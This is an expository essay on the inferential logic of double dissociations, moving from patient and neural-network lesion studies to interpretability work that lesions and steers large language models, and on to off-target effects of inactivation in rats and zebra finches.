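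If each task's score only rises or only falls as r increases, then plotting X against Y for every value of r gives a curve that also only rises or only falls. The points of a reversed association cannot all lie on such a curve, so they rule out any single quantity with a consistent effect on each task, even one that helps one task and harms the other.

The intact system supplies a third data point. Suppose it scores 0.95 on both tasks in the table. Both scores rise from lesion A to the intact system, while from lesion A to lesion B one rises and the other falls. This is a reversed association if the small drops from 0.95 to 0.9 are real. Now suppose the intact system scores 0.9 on both tasks, so that each lesion leaves one task unimpaired. A single quantity could then still explain all the scores, because X might fail when there is too much of it and Y when there is too little, with the intact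 system in between. A perfectly clean double dissociation is therefore harder to interpret than one in which each lesion also slightly impairs the other task. A third lesion that lowered both scores would rule out the single-quantity explanation.

Dunn and Kirsner thought that a reversed association also required the underlying processes to be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with an example in which performance on task X is the sum of two processes, p and q, and q always equals −p², so p determines q. The score on X is p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on task Y simply rises with p, the two tasks show a reversed association even though the processes are not independent. Excluding such linked processes requires assuming that all the relations involved run in the same direction. Under that assumption, the ordinary crossed pattern already excludes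 a single process, and the stronger test is unnecessary.

### Blisters, prawns and a memory circuit

Many neuropsychologists went further and inferred from a double dissociation that X and Y have separate modules. The proof does not support this inference. It shows only that more than one quantity matters, which is a much weaker claim than that each task has its own system.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, illustrates the difference with two athletes. One has blisters from javelin practice and can still put the shot. The other has blisters from putting the shot and can still throw the javelin. If bodies were invisible and we saw only the javelins and shots in flight, we might infer that the two events use different motor systems. But both use the whole body and the same hand, and they differ only in which patches of skin take the pressure. Likewise, one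 person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but both foods pass through the same digestive system.

Davies gives the general form of this objection. Suppose tasks X and Y both use modules M1 and M2, but X depends more on M1 and Y more on M2. Partial damage to M1 then impairs mostly X, and partial damage to M2 impairs mostly Y. This produces a double dissociation even though both tasks use both modules.

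In another of Chater's examples, two tasks dissociate even though they normally use the same parts of the body. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write properly but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures the legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The tasks dissociate only because each has a substitute for a different injured part.

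Chater and Ganis tested the inference on a system with a known design, an electronic circuit that stores a single bit. The circuit received a stream of a's and b's and had two tasks, selected by a control signal. In repetition, it copied each letter to the output as it arrived. In rehearsal, it held on to one letter and ignored the letters that followed. Its seven components were two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates.

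They damaged it in every way on their list. They cut each wire, fixed the output of an AND or OR gate at 0 or 1, made such a gate pass on just one of its inputs, or short-circuited a NOT gate. Five lesions abolished repetition alone, nine abolished rehearsal alone, and sixteen abolished both. A neuropsychologist who saw only these results might well propose a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a switch that chooses between them.

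The circuit's two AND gates let the input in or keep it out, and its two OR gates form a loop that holds the current value. Both tasks use both pairs, so the circuit's components do not correspond to the tasks. The same is true of the game-playing processor that Jonas and Kording lesioned.

These results are consistent with the monotonicity proof, because damage to this circuit does not vary along a single scale of severity. A faulty AND gate could in principle behave like any of the 16 possible two-input gates. Two faults that change the same number of its responses may still have quite different effects on repetition and rehearsal.

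### Double dissociations in neural networks

A circuit of seven gates has no spare parts, but Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, argued that the same problem arises in systems that spread their knowledge over many units. He began with two patients with reading disorders. C.A.V. could read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while P.W. could read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. Some psychologists had taken this crossover as evidence that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

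Plaut lesioned a network that he and Shallice had built to read words aloud by way of their meaning. Letter units fed a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), which fed 98 units for features of meaning, and further layers turned the meaning into sounds. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a rough pattern toward the nearest learned meaning. The network had learned 40 words, and the abstract ones had fewer features of meaning than the concrete ones (*Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*).

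Removing connections from the letters to the hidden layer impaired mainly abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units impaired mainly concrete words. Yet the network had no part dedicated to either kind of word. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that concrete words have more semantic features and so rely heavily on the clean-up units, while abstract words rely more on the direct connections from the letters.

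Lesions of equal size at the same site also varied in their effects. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports, in a summary of Plaut's work, that random damage to either pathway could impair either kind of word more than the other. This is a problem for studies of single patients, since the patient may not be typical of people with the same damage.

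Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no hidden layer. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 units for features of meaning, and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions of the network on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, nearly all the patients did worse on concrete words.

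This is weaker evidence than Plaut's two sites, for two reasons. Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation whenever some networks did worse on one kind of word and some did worse on the other. This is the comparison across rows, which can miss a resource artifact. They also measured error as the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of meaning. A network that produced nothing would have a larger error on concrete words because they have more features to miss, so part of the apparent deficit for concrete words may come from the measure.

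Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, criticized the use of rare cases more directly. They trained a network with 130 input, 200 hidden and 160 output units to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They lesioned one trained copy 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3 percent of its connections. All the lesions were equally severe, and the network had only one route from input to output.

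For each class of words, the scores after these lesions formed a skewed bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, and a few did very little or a great deal. Because the scores for different classes were only partly correlated, some lesions spared regular verbs and ruined irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Such opposite cases appeared for nearly every pair of word classes, though for regular and irregular verbs extreme cases were scarce in one direction. Juola and Plunkett compared this to an emergency ward, where most head injuries are unremarkable and only the strange ones get into the journals. Plunkett and Bandelow argued in a follow-up, *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, that such results can arise even if training has not given different regions of the network different specialties.

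Some of the scatter comes from how the simulation was set up. The set included only 26 irregular nouns, of which the intact network got 20 right, so a single noun shifted that score by 5 percentage points. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which the network made the most errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Their point about selection still holds. Suppose that a random lesion of a shared system has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a large dissociation in a given direction. If a researcher picks two lesions in advance and predicts the direction of each, the chance of getting both by luck is 1 in 40,000. But 1,065 random lesions would produce, on average, about five large dissociations in each direction.

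### Larger networks and the dispute over "module"

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, suspected that many of these results came from the small size of the networks. They trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to copy patterns of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits of any pattern that began with 1111 or 0000. This gave 224 patterns that followed the copying rule and 32 exceptions.

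Removing one particular hidden unit caused errors on 0.9 percent of the rule patterns and 50 percent of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50 percent of the rule patterns and 25 percent of the exceptions. Together, these results form a double dissociation within a single small network. The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but it still depended heavily on a few of them. Shallice had already dismissed such demonstrations, arguing that a properly distributed network would not depend so much on any one unit.

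In larger networks, Bullinaria and Chater found that the double dissociations disappeared, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items were always more robust. Bullinaria explains why with a network that learns to read. Training it on "dint" also improves its reading of "tint", while training it on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" worse. Because regular words help one another in this way, the network learns them sooner, and its output for them ends up further from the point where it would change to a wrong answer. Frequent words gain a similar margin through repetition. Random damage gradually shrinks these margins, and the words with the smallest margins fail first. More damage makes more words fail, but in the same order.

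Lesions give reliable results only if no single unit contributes much. Bullinaria compared each hidden unit's contribution to an output with the total of all contributions. Very few contributions were larger than the total in a network with 100 hidden units, but many were in a network with 30, so removing one such unit could swing the output either way. He concluded that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its lesions give reliable results. By this standard, Plaut's layers of ten units were small, and Juola and Plunkett's 200 hidden units may also have been few for more than 3,000 word forms.

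In his main reply to Plaut, Bullinaria accepted that the two lesions have opposite effects. He saw no conflict with his own results, because the two sites plainly do different jobs. He wrote that the only disagreement was over whether to call the sites modules. Some psychologists require a module to be innate and sealed off from the rest of the mind, and others require neither, so he suggested avoiding the word. His reply describes Plaut's average results fairly, but it also concedes the main point against the traditional inference. Neuropsychologists had inferred one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, and neither site was such a module.

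Bullinaria also found an exception to the rule that large networks show only single dissociations. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared in training. At a ratio of around 30 to 1, the advantage of regularity roughly balanced the advantage of frequency. Light damage then impaired mostly the regular items, and heavy damage mostly the irregular ones. He obtained crossed scores in a fully distributed network by using two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections, and choosing the amount of each.

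Bullinaria needed both kinds of damage because, as the proof shows, if more of one kind lowers both scores, no two amounts of it can make the scores cross. English has the necessary balance built in to some extent, because irregular words tend to survive in a language only if people use them often, so the careful balancing is less unnatural than it may seem. Bullinaria still thought that each real case would need checking.

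Part of a patient's dissociation may also reflect relearning, because most patients are tested after some recovery. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and found only a small difference in how well it handled different types of word. That difference grew into a strong dissociation when they retrained the damaged network.

### An ordinary argument for the best explanation

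Davies thinks that many of these objections are aimed at the view that a double dissociation proves there are separate components, which nobody should hold because no scientific theory follows logically from the evidence for it. He remarks that there are papers with titles about what double dissociations prove and why they don't mean much, but none with similar titles about reaction times or evidence in general. A double dissociation supports separate components if they explain it better than the alternatives do. Counterexamples add alternatives, which makes the argument harder to make but doesn't refute it.

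K.F.'s normal learning, for example, was very hard to explain if everything has to pass through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. It made a second route much more plausible, though it did not prove that memory has two separate modules. Glymour had argued that patient data may be unable to identify the correct diagram of the mind. Davies replies that they don't need to, as long as they can shift support from one theory to another.

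This is a good account of how neuropsychologists ought to argue, but they did not always argue this way. Teuber wrote of conclusive proof. Bullinaria and Chater quote a 1976 paper predicting that double dissociations would yield at least a taxonomy of functional subsystems. Shallice himself complained that psychologists had begun to treat such explanations as if they had almost the force of logic. He also gave a counterexample that needs no simulation. One patient may be blind at 15 degrees from the center of gaze and see perfectly at 9 degrees, and another the reverse. The visual cortex is a continuous map, so this double dissociation does not imply separate modules for the two positions.

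Bullinaria and Chater had already argued, much as Davies does, that the value of a double dissociation depends on how well a theory predicts it and how well rival theories do. The network experiments are useful evidence about the rivals. They suggest that a shared system rarely produces crossed scores by accident when many units each contribute a little, but does so easily when a few units are crucial or when the researcher has picked the strangest cases.

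Even a single dissociation can be informative if it is hard enough for a rival theory to reproduce. Chater, who doubts double dissociation as a general principle, gives the example of patients who can read most words but not made-up ones. One such patient, W.B., read 90 percent of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words. Some types of network have trouble producing that pattern no matter how one damages them. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995), in *Can neuropsychological evidence inform connectionist modelling?*, also defended using patient data to constrain network models, in their case models of spelling.

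The conclusions that survive depend on which comparison the researcher has made:

| Result | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One lesion impairs X and spares Y | An equal loss on all tasks | One resource of which X needs more |
| Each lesion leaves a different task better off, but the scores do not cross between lesions | One task being the more fragile at every level of damage | One resource on which the two tasks depend in differently shaped ways |
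| The scores cross between lesions | Any one quantity that helps both tasks | One quantity that helps one task and harms the other; shared parts that matter to different degrees |
| Reversed association | Any one quantity with a consistent effect on each task | Several processes in one shared system, which may not be independent |

Each row assumes that the differences are larger than chance would produce, given how many lesions the researcher tried. If the scores cross, and we assume that the underlying quantity helps both tasks, the researcher can conclude that the two lesions differ in kind and not only in severity. One lesion damages something that matters more to X, and the other damages something that matters more to Y. This is true of the blisters, the memory circuit and Plaut's network. But the researcher can't tell from the scores what those things do, or whether either serves only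 one task.

More evidence about the lesions can narrow down the possible explanations. Cognitive neuropsychologists do not require the two lesions to be in different places, but Davies points out that knowing where they are can make a double dissociation better evidence for one theory over another. If many lesions at one site all impair X more than Y, and many at another site do the opposite, chance selection of extreme cases from the tails of a bell curve is no longer a plausible explanation. Researchers can rarely find this many comparable lesions in patients, but they can make them in an artificial network, as Juola and Plunkett did when they lesioned one network 1,065 times.

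## Double dissociation tests in language models

Neuropsychologists often had only two patients to compare, but researchers can lesion a language model in dozens of places and test every damaged version on every task. *The Neuroscience Lens* calls the resulting table a dissociation matrix. Each row is a lesion, each column is a task, and each cell shows how much that lesion lowers performance on that task.

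### How to read a dissociation matrix

If the rows and columns are in the same order, each cell on the diagonal pairs a task with the lesion aimed at it. A large value there means the model needs the damaged part for that task. According to the *Lens*, most studies of circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task) report only these cells. The cells off the diagonal show how much each lesion impairs the other tasks.

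A row of large values points to a part that many tasks depend on, like a computer's power supply. A column of large values may mean that the task relies on many parts of the model, as the *Lens* suggests, or that the task is so fragile that almost any damage disrupts it.

The *Lens* recommends reporting the ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal effects for each lesion. This ratio compares different tasks, so it can't exclude a resource artifact. For a double dissociation, as with two patients, each task's own lesion must harm it more than the other task's lesion does, which researchers can check by comparing effects down the columns of the matrix. A matrix of 46 tasks has 1,035 pairs to check.

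### Four domains in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built a matrix of this size in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. They used six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

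Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron in the MLP layers, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in its activity between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that activity shifts the model's preference for the right answer. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing each neuron's activity without a separate run for each. They then selected the top 0.1 percent of the neurons that favored the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

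To make a lesion, the researchers ran the model on one task but gave the neurons selected for another task the values they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. They did this for 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Its neurons, its own tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
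|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last column of numbers compares the effects of different lesions on the same tasks. In every domain, lesions to the domain's own neurons did more harm than lesions to other neurons, so on average the scores cross. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where neither difference was statistically significant. The headline figure also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains are weighted equally, the average drop within a domain is 19.1 points.

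Han and colleagues lesioned language neurons during an arithmetic problem by replacing their values with those from a second problem with one number changed. Both problems are equally grammatical, so a neuron that handles only grammar would have nearly the same value on both. Replacing that value would do almost nothing, even if the model needed the neuron to read the problem. When the neurons and the task belong to the same domain, the method instead overstates the effect of the lesion, because the new values favor the wrong answer.

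Zero ablation avoids both problems, though it can disrupt later layers in other ways. Han and colleagues tried it on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The corresponding drops were 6.2 and 0.7 points for formal reasoning, 3.7 and 0.6 for physical reasoning, and 1.5 and 0.6 for social reasoning. The lesions were still selective, but much of the original damage had come from the misleading values.

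The size of the lesion also affects how domain-specific the damage is. When Han and colleagues used their original method to replace the top 5 percent of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specific to its domain, but lower-ranked neurons are much less so.

In the six large models Han and colleagues examined, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of their selected neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. To check whether the test materials produced the four groups, they also examined GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters. Its selected neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate formal, physical and social reasoning from each other. GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77 percent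 of the language pairs, but in only 3 percent of the formal, 5 percent of the physical and 9 percent of the social pairs.

This comparison suggests that the materials alone do not produce the grouping. It covers only shared neurons, since Han and colleagues did not lesion GPT-2. It also can't distinguish reasoning from recognizing a familiar format, because a model that fails the tasks may do neither. Seven of the nine physical tasks used one template with two solved examples, and most of the arithmetic answers were numbers. Han and colleagues found that similarity in the prompts' wording reproduced the four domains much less well than shared neurons did, but they did not control for the type of answer.

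### Separating the ability from the format

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, separately varied the input format and the ability being tested. They traced circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar. The circuit for spelling out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words differed from the circuit for calculating its value, even though the input was the same. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the input format.

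They also filled in a matrix in which each row is a circuit they kept. They left one task's circuit intact, overwrote all the other connections with values from an altered prompt, and measured how much of another task's performance survived, which is called cross-task faithfulness. This matrix shows which parts are sufficient for a task, whereas a lesion matrix shows which are necessary. Arithmetic and grammar circuits each did poorly on the other's tasks.

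The arithmetic and grammar circuits could not do each other's tasks, even when the tasks had a similar structure. In one task, the model had to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to identify the head word of the lowest phrase in "many students study". This result fits some of the evidence from patients. Kisako and colleagues cite people with severely impaired grammar who could still do calculations with nested brackets.

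However, the circuit for calculating could not fully do the arithmetic parsing task either. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not calculate by parsing an expression step by step, as people are taught to do. If so, a researcher who assumed that parsing is a stage of calculation would misread both columns of the matrix.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, got a less clear result with similar methods. They compared five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional ones, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. If a model had a unified language network, the circuits for the formal tasks should overlap heavily. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 both between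 two functional circuits and between one of each. But when they kept one circuit and overwrote the rest, the circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

Overlap is a crude measure when circuits differ in size. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 percent of a model's connections on average, and the one for recalling an object's color contained 3.00 percent. Their overlap could hardly exceed 0.24 even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. Kisako and colleagues add that a few shared connections may account for much of what the circuits do, so low overlap doesn't establish that two mechanisms are independent.

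The choice of unit may explain part of the disagreement with Han and colleagues. In Han and colleagues' study, language tasks shared 9.9 percent of the selected neurons with one another, compared with the 15 percent overlap that Hanna and colleagues found. The studies differ more on the overlap between language and other tasks, which was 1.0 percent of neurons for Han and colleagues and 11 percent of connections for Hanna and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP block as a single unit, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same block would appear to share its connections.

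### Localizers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists often find a brain network with a localizer, a pair of conditions that differ in the ability of interest. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. When they zeroed the top 1 percent, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but when they zeroed the same number of random units, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

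This result fills in the language row only for language tasks, and AlKhamissi and colleagues doubt that the model would do any better on the others. They argue that without these units a model can't understand its input, so it fails any task presented in words. Han and colleagues found that lesioning language neurons had only a tiny effect on other domains, which seems to contradict this argument, but the lesions were very different. Each unit that AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed was one entry of the residual stream after a layer, so zeroing it erased whatever all the earlier components had written there. Han and colleagues replaced or zeroed individual MLP neurons, and the share of units they lesioned was a tenth as large.

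Hanna and colleagues also object that a method that looks for large differences in activity tends to select the few units in these models whose values are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Zeroing such units can severely damage a model whatever their role. A random set of the same size would rarely contain as many of them, so the comparison with random units can't rule out this explanation for the damage.

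Localizers for reasoning and social understanding worked in only some of the models AlKhamissi and colleagues tested. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. The social localizer contrasted stories about a mistaken belief with stories about an outdated photograph, and the mathematical one contrasted hard sums with easy ones. Zeroing the top-ranked 1 percent of units did not lower performance significantly more than the controls did. On one mathematics test, zeroing the lowest-ranked units lowered performance the most.

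Jamaa and colleagues describe the lowest-ranked units as the least activated. But they ranked units by the difference between two conditions, so some of these units may have responded strongly to the easy sums. That would make them a poor stand-in for uninvolved units. A more damaging finding is that zeroing the units from the mathematical localizer did more harm on all three tests of social understanding than zeroing those from the social localizer.

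These failures are stronger evidence against the localizers than against specialization, because a unit can respond differently to two kinds of story without affecting the answer. Attribution patching also accounts for each neuron's influence on the output, which may be why Han and colleagues found more selective lesions.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Other researchers use the symptoms of aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) to describe how a damaged model's language breaks down. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* analyzes 112,426 outputs from five models with about a billion parameters each, after lesions to different weight matrices. Damage to the MLP layers caused at least one symptom in 59.4 percent of responses, and damage to attention in 56.8 percent. MLP lesions produced relatively more text that was vague or off topic, while attention lesions produced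 relatively more problems with fluency and word form.

This crossed pattern is faint, with no single symptom differing by more than a few percentage points between the two kinds of lesion. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the total number of symptoms, though they acknowledge that they did not perfectly match the lesions for overall impact. The mix of symptoms also differed from that in patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4 percent of the models' outputs and 10.9 percent of the human texts, while unclear meaning was about three times as common in the human texts.

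*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for lesions that would produce a chosen type of aphasia. Speech in Broca's aphasia is halting and ungrammatical, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They zeroed attention heads until a classifier trained on patients' speech classified the output as the chosen type, then restored any heads that weren't needed for the effect. Across these two types and a third target, aphasia of any type, the search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases.

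A lesion that makes one answer resemble Broca's aphasia and another that makes one resemble Wernicke's do not establish a double dissociation. When the researchers gave the lesioned models new prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The damage did carry over to short questions about comprehension and repetition, where the models' median score fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. The two kinds of lesion also overlapped, with a median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion also present in the larger one. The search had found heads whose loss gave a particular answer the right appearance, so its success on that answer is weak evidence about how the model organizes language.

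### Could one undivided network produce these results?

Juola and Plunkett showed that random lesions to a shared network produce opposite deficits if a researcher picks the most extreme cases. The Cinderella lesions are open to this objection because the search kept only lesions that gave the chosen result. Han and colleagues largely avoid it because they selected neurons on one task, tested them on different tasks, and averaged over every pair in six models. Extreme cases that arose by chance would not match the same four domains each time.

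Their results also count against a resource artifact, because the most harmful lesion changed with the domain. Small scale, as in Plaut's network, doesn't explain the pattern either, because each lesion involved more than a thousand neurons in a model with over a million.

But Plaut's main point still holds. Language models, like his network, could consist largely of parts that serve every domain to different degrees. The 16.6-point drop across domains after the wider lesions fits this possibility well. Han and colleagues studied only MLP neurons, so their lesions don't show how far the domains share attention heads.

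They conclude that language models develop the same modular organization as the human brain. The matrix supports a weaker claim, that the neurons with the greatest influence on a task tend to specialize by domain. The comparison with the brain is also partly a hypothesis, because researchers have not tested many of the 46 tasks against brain activity. A better control than GPT-2 would be a network that performs all the tasks well but is known to have no such specialization, because it would show how large the off-diagonal effects are when tasks share the same parts.

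### Two directions and two behaviors

The same logic can test whether a steering direction is specific. Suppose a model flatters its users and wanders off topic, and a researcher has found a direction S for sycophancy and a direction D for digression. Subtracting S and counting flattering answers tests only one combination of intervention and behavior. A full test measures both behaviors under each intervention and in the unsteered model, using the same new prompts.

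The two interventions should be equally strong, but giving them the same α does not ensure this, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Increasing each intervention until it halves its target behavior would fix in advance the on-target effects that the test is meant to measure. It is better to match them on a measure unrelated to either behavior, such as the model's loss (the average negative log-probability it assigns to the actual next token) on ordinary factual text. The researcher adjusts each intervention until it raises this loss by the same small amount, say 0.02 nats per token.

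Directional ablation has no α to adjust, but one can delete only part of the direction:

h′ = h − β(v·h)v

where β runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full deletion). If a direction is nearly inactive in factual text, deleting it will barely raise the loss even at β = 1. The neutral text should therefore resemble the test prompts in format, for example questions from users who express no opinion. Repeating the test at several levels of loss guards against an unlucky choice of strength.

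The scale matters as well. A fall from 60 to 50 percent and a fall from 12 to 2 percent are both ten points, but the second nearly eliminates the behavior. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, reflect this difference. The first fall is 0.41 on this scale and the second is 1.90. Here is a hypothetical result with matched strengths, with the change in log-odds in brackets:

| Hypothetical test | Sycophantic answers | Digressive answers |
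|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60% | 40% |
| S subtracted | 20% (−1.79) | 36% (−0.17) |
| D subtracted | 55% (−0.20) | 12% (−1.59) |

Sycophancy is lower after subtracting S than after subtracting D, and the reverse holds for digression. This crossover doesn't depend on the scale, because converting percentages to log-odds never changes which of two rates is higher. The scale matters only for judging how selective each direction is. Subtracting random directions of matched size would show how much of each drop any disturbance of that size causes.

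If subtracting S really causes the small off-target drop in digression, from 40 to 36 percent, the table shows a reversed association, which is stronger evidence against a single underlying quantity than crossed scores alone. But each rate comes from 400 separate prompts, so the standard error of that four-point difference is about 3.4 points. The researcher would need more prompts or a paired comparison to tell whether the drop is real.

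*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tests for a double dissociation with two steering directions, one for Broca's aphasia and one for Wernicke's, though the researchers added the directions to produce symptoms. They computed each direction in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on patients' speech and on healthy speakers' speech. On new prompts, at least one of two experts labeled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like after steering toward Broca's aphasia, compared with 13 of 77 after steering toward Wernicke's. At least one expert labeled 44 of 77 answers Wernicke-like after steering toward Wernicke's, compared with 9 of 76 after steering toward Broca's.

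The scores crossed even though the two directions were very similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 means the same direction). After the researchers removed a large component common to all the aphasic speech, the remaining parts pointed partly away from each other. A single axis with Broca's aphasia at one end and Wernicke's at the other could therefore explain much of the crossing. The researchers also set each steering strength to the lowest level that produced the intended type of aphasia on the original prompt, so they matched the directions by their effects on their own targets rather than on a neutral measure.

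### False dissociations from strength and floor effects

Now suppose that S and D both do nothing except make answers shorter. Flattery declines steadily as answers shrink, while digressions continue until the answers are very short and then nearly disappear. A researcher who subtracts S weakly and D strongly might find this:

| Hypothetical mismatch | Sycophantic answers | Digressive answers |
|---|---|---|
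| Unsteered | 60% | 40% |
| S subtracted weakly | 40% (−0.81) | 38% (−0.08) |
| D subtracted strongly | 30% (−1.25) | 5% (−2.54) |

Within each row, S and D seem to target sycophancy and digression respectively, in either percentages or log-odds. Within each column, however, D lowers the behavior more than S does. At matched strengths, the two rows would be the same.

Steering too strongly can produce a false double dissociation from a single vector. Suppose a researcher subtracts one vector at two strengths. The mild dose lowers sycophancy to 50 percent and digression to 35 percent. The strong dose garbles the text, as happened when Chen and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B too strongly. Garbled text contains no flattery, so sycophancy falls to 5 percent, but raters count it as off topic, so digression rises to 70 percent. The mild dose leaves less digression and the strong dose leaves less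 sycophancy, although both use the same vector. Scoring garbled answers separately would expose the error, and the classifier in the aphasia experiments had a category for them.

Floor effects arise when a behavior is already so rare that it can't fall much further. Suppose S and D each lower the log-odds of both sycophancy and digression by 1.6. A researcher tests S on prompts that invite flattery, where 60 percent of answers are sycophantic and 4 percent digress. Sycophancy falls by 37 points, to 23 percent, and digression falls by only 3 points, to 0.8 percent. The researcher then tests D on prompts that invite digression, where the starting rates are reversed. Digression falls by 37 points and sycophancy by 3. In percentage points, this looks like an almost perfect double dissociation, even though S and D have identical effects.

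Log-odds would in principle show that the effects are equal, but with 200 prompts the rarer behavior would drop from about eight answers to two, too few to measure the change well. The researcher should instead test both directions on one mixed set of prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model shows each behavior often enough to detect a drop.

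## When a deficit overstates what the target does

Even when a researcher has matched two interventions for strength, part of a deficit may be an off-target effect, a change in behavior caused by disturbing parts other than the intended target. Off-target effects make the target look more important than it is. One example in the brain is diaschisis, the clinical term for a local lesion's temporary effects on distant, connected areas.

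### Skills that survive a lesion but not an injection

Many neuroscientists prefer reversible inactivation to permanent lesions because it gives the brain no time to compensate. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that this speed has a drawback. They chose two learned skills that animals keep after permanent lesions to particular brain sites, then briefly silenced those sites.

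Otchy and colleagues injected the silencing drug muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat develops its own precise sequence of paw movements for this task. The same laboratory had already found that rats keep the skill after losing motor cortex, and the researchers estimated that the drug directly affected a much smaller volume than those lesions had removed. Yet the rats' performance dropped sharply and their paw movements became disorganized. Even the rat given the weakest dose did badly, but when the researchers later lesioned its motor cortex, it performed the skill as well as before ten days after surgery. Stimulating motor cortex with light, too weakly to move a resting rat, also disrupted the skill.

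The researchers found the same mismatch in zebra finches. A finch's courtship song depends on HVC, an area that seems to generate the song's timing and that receives excitatory input from the nucleus interface, or Nif. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides began singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were much as before. But when the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the songs degraded within about 20 minutes until they resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song unchanged.

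The researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC on the same side. The current destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif in four of 11 birds. In those four, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped immediately and came back over the next few hours. The birds started singing again after about 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Even when a song sounded roughly normal, HVC activity during it was very different from before. The song was back to normal by the second day, and by the third the remaining difference in HVC activity was no larger than the usual drift in such recordings. The current itself probably did not cause these changes, since HVC activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

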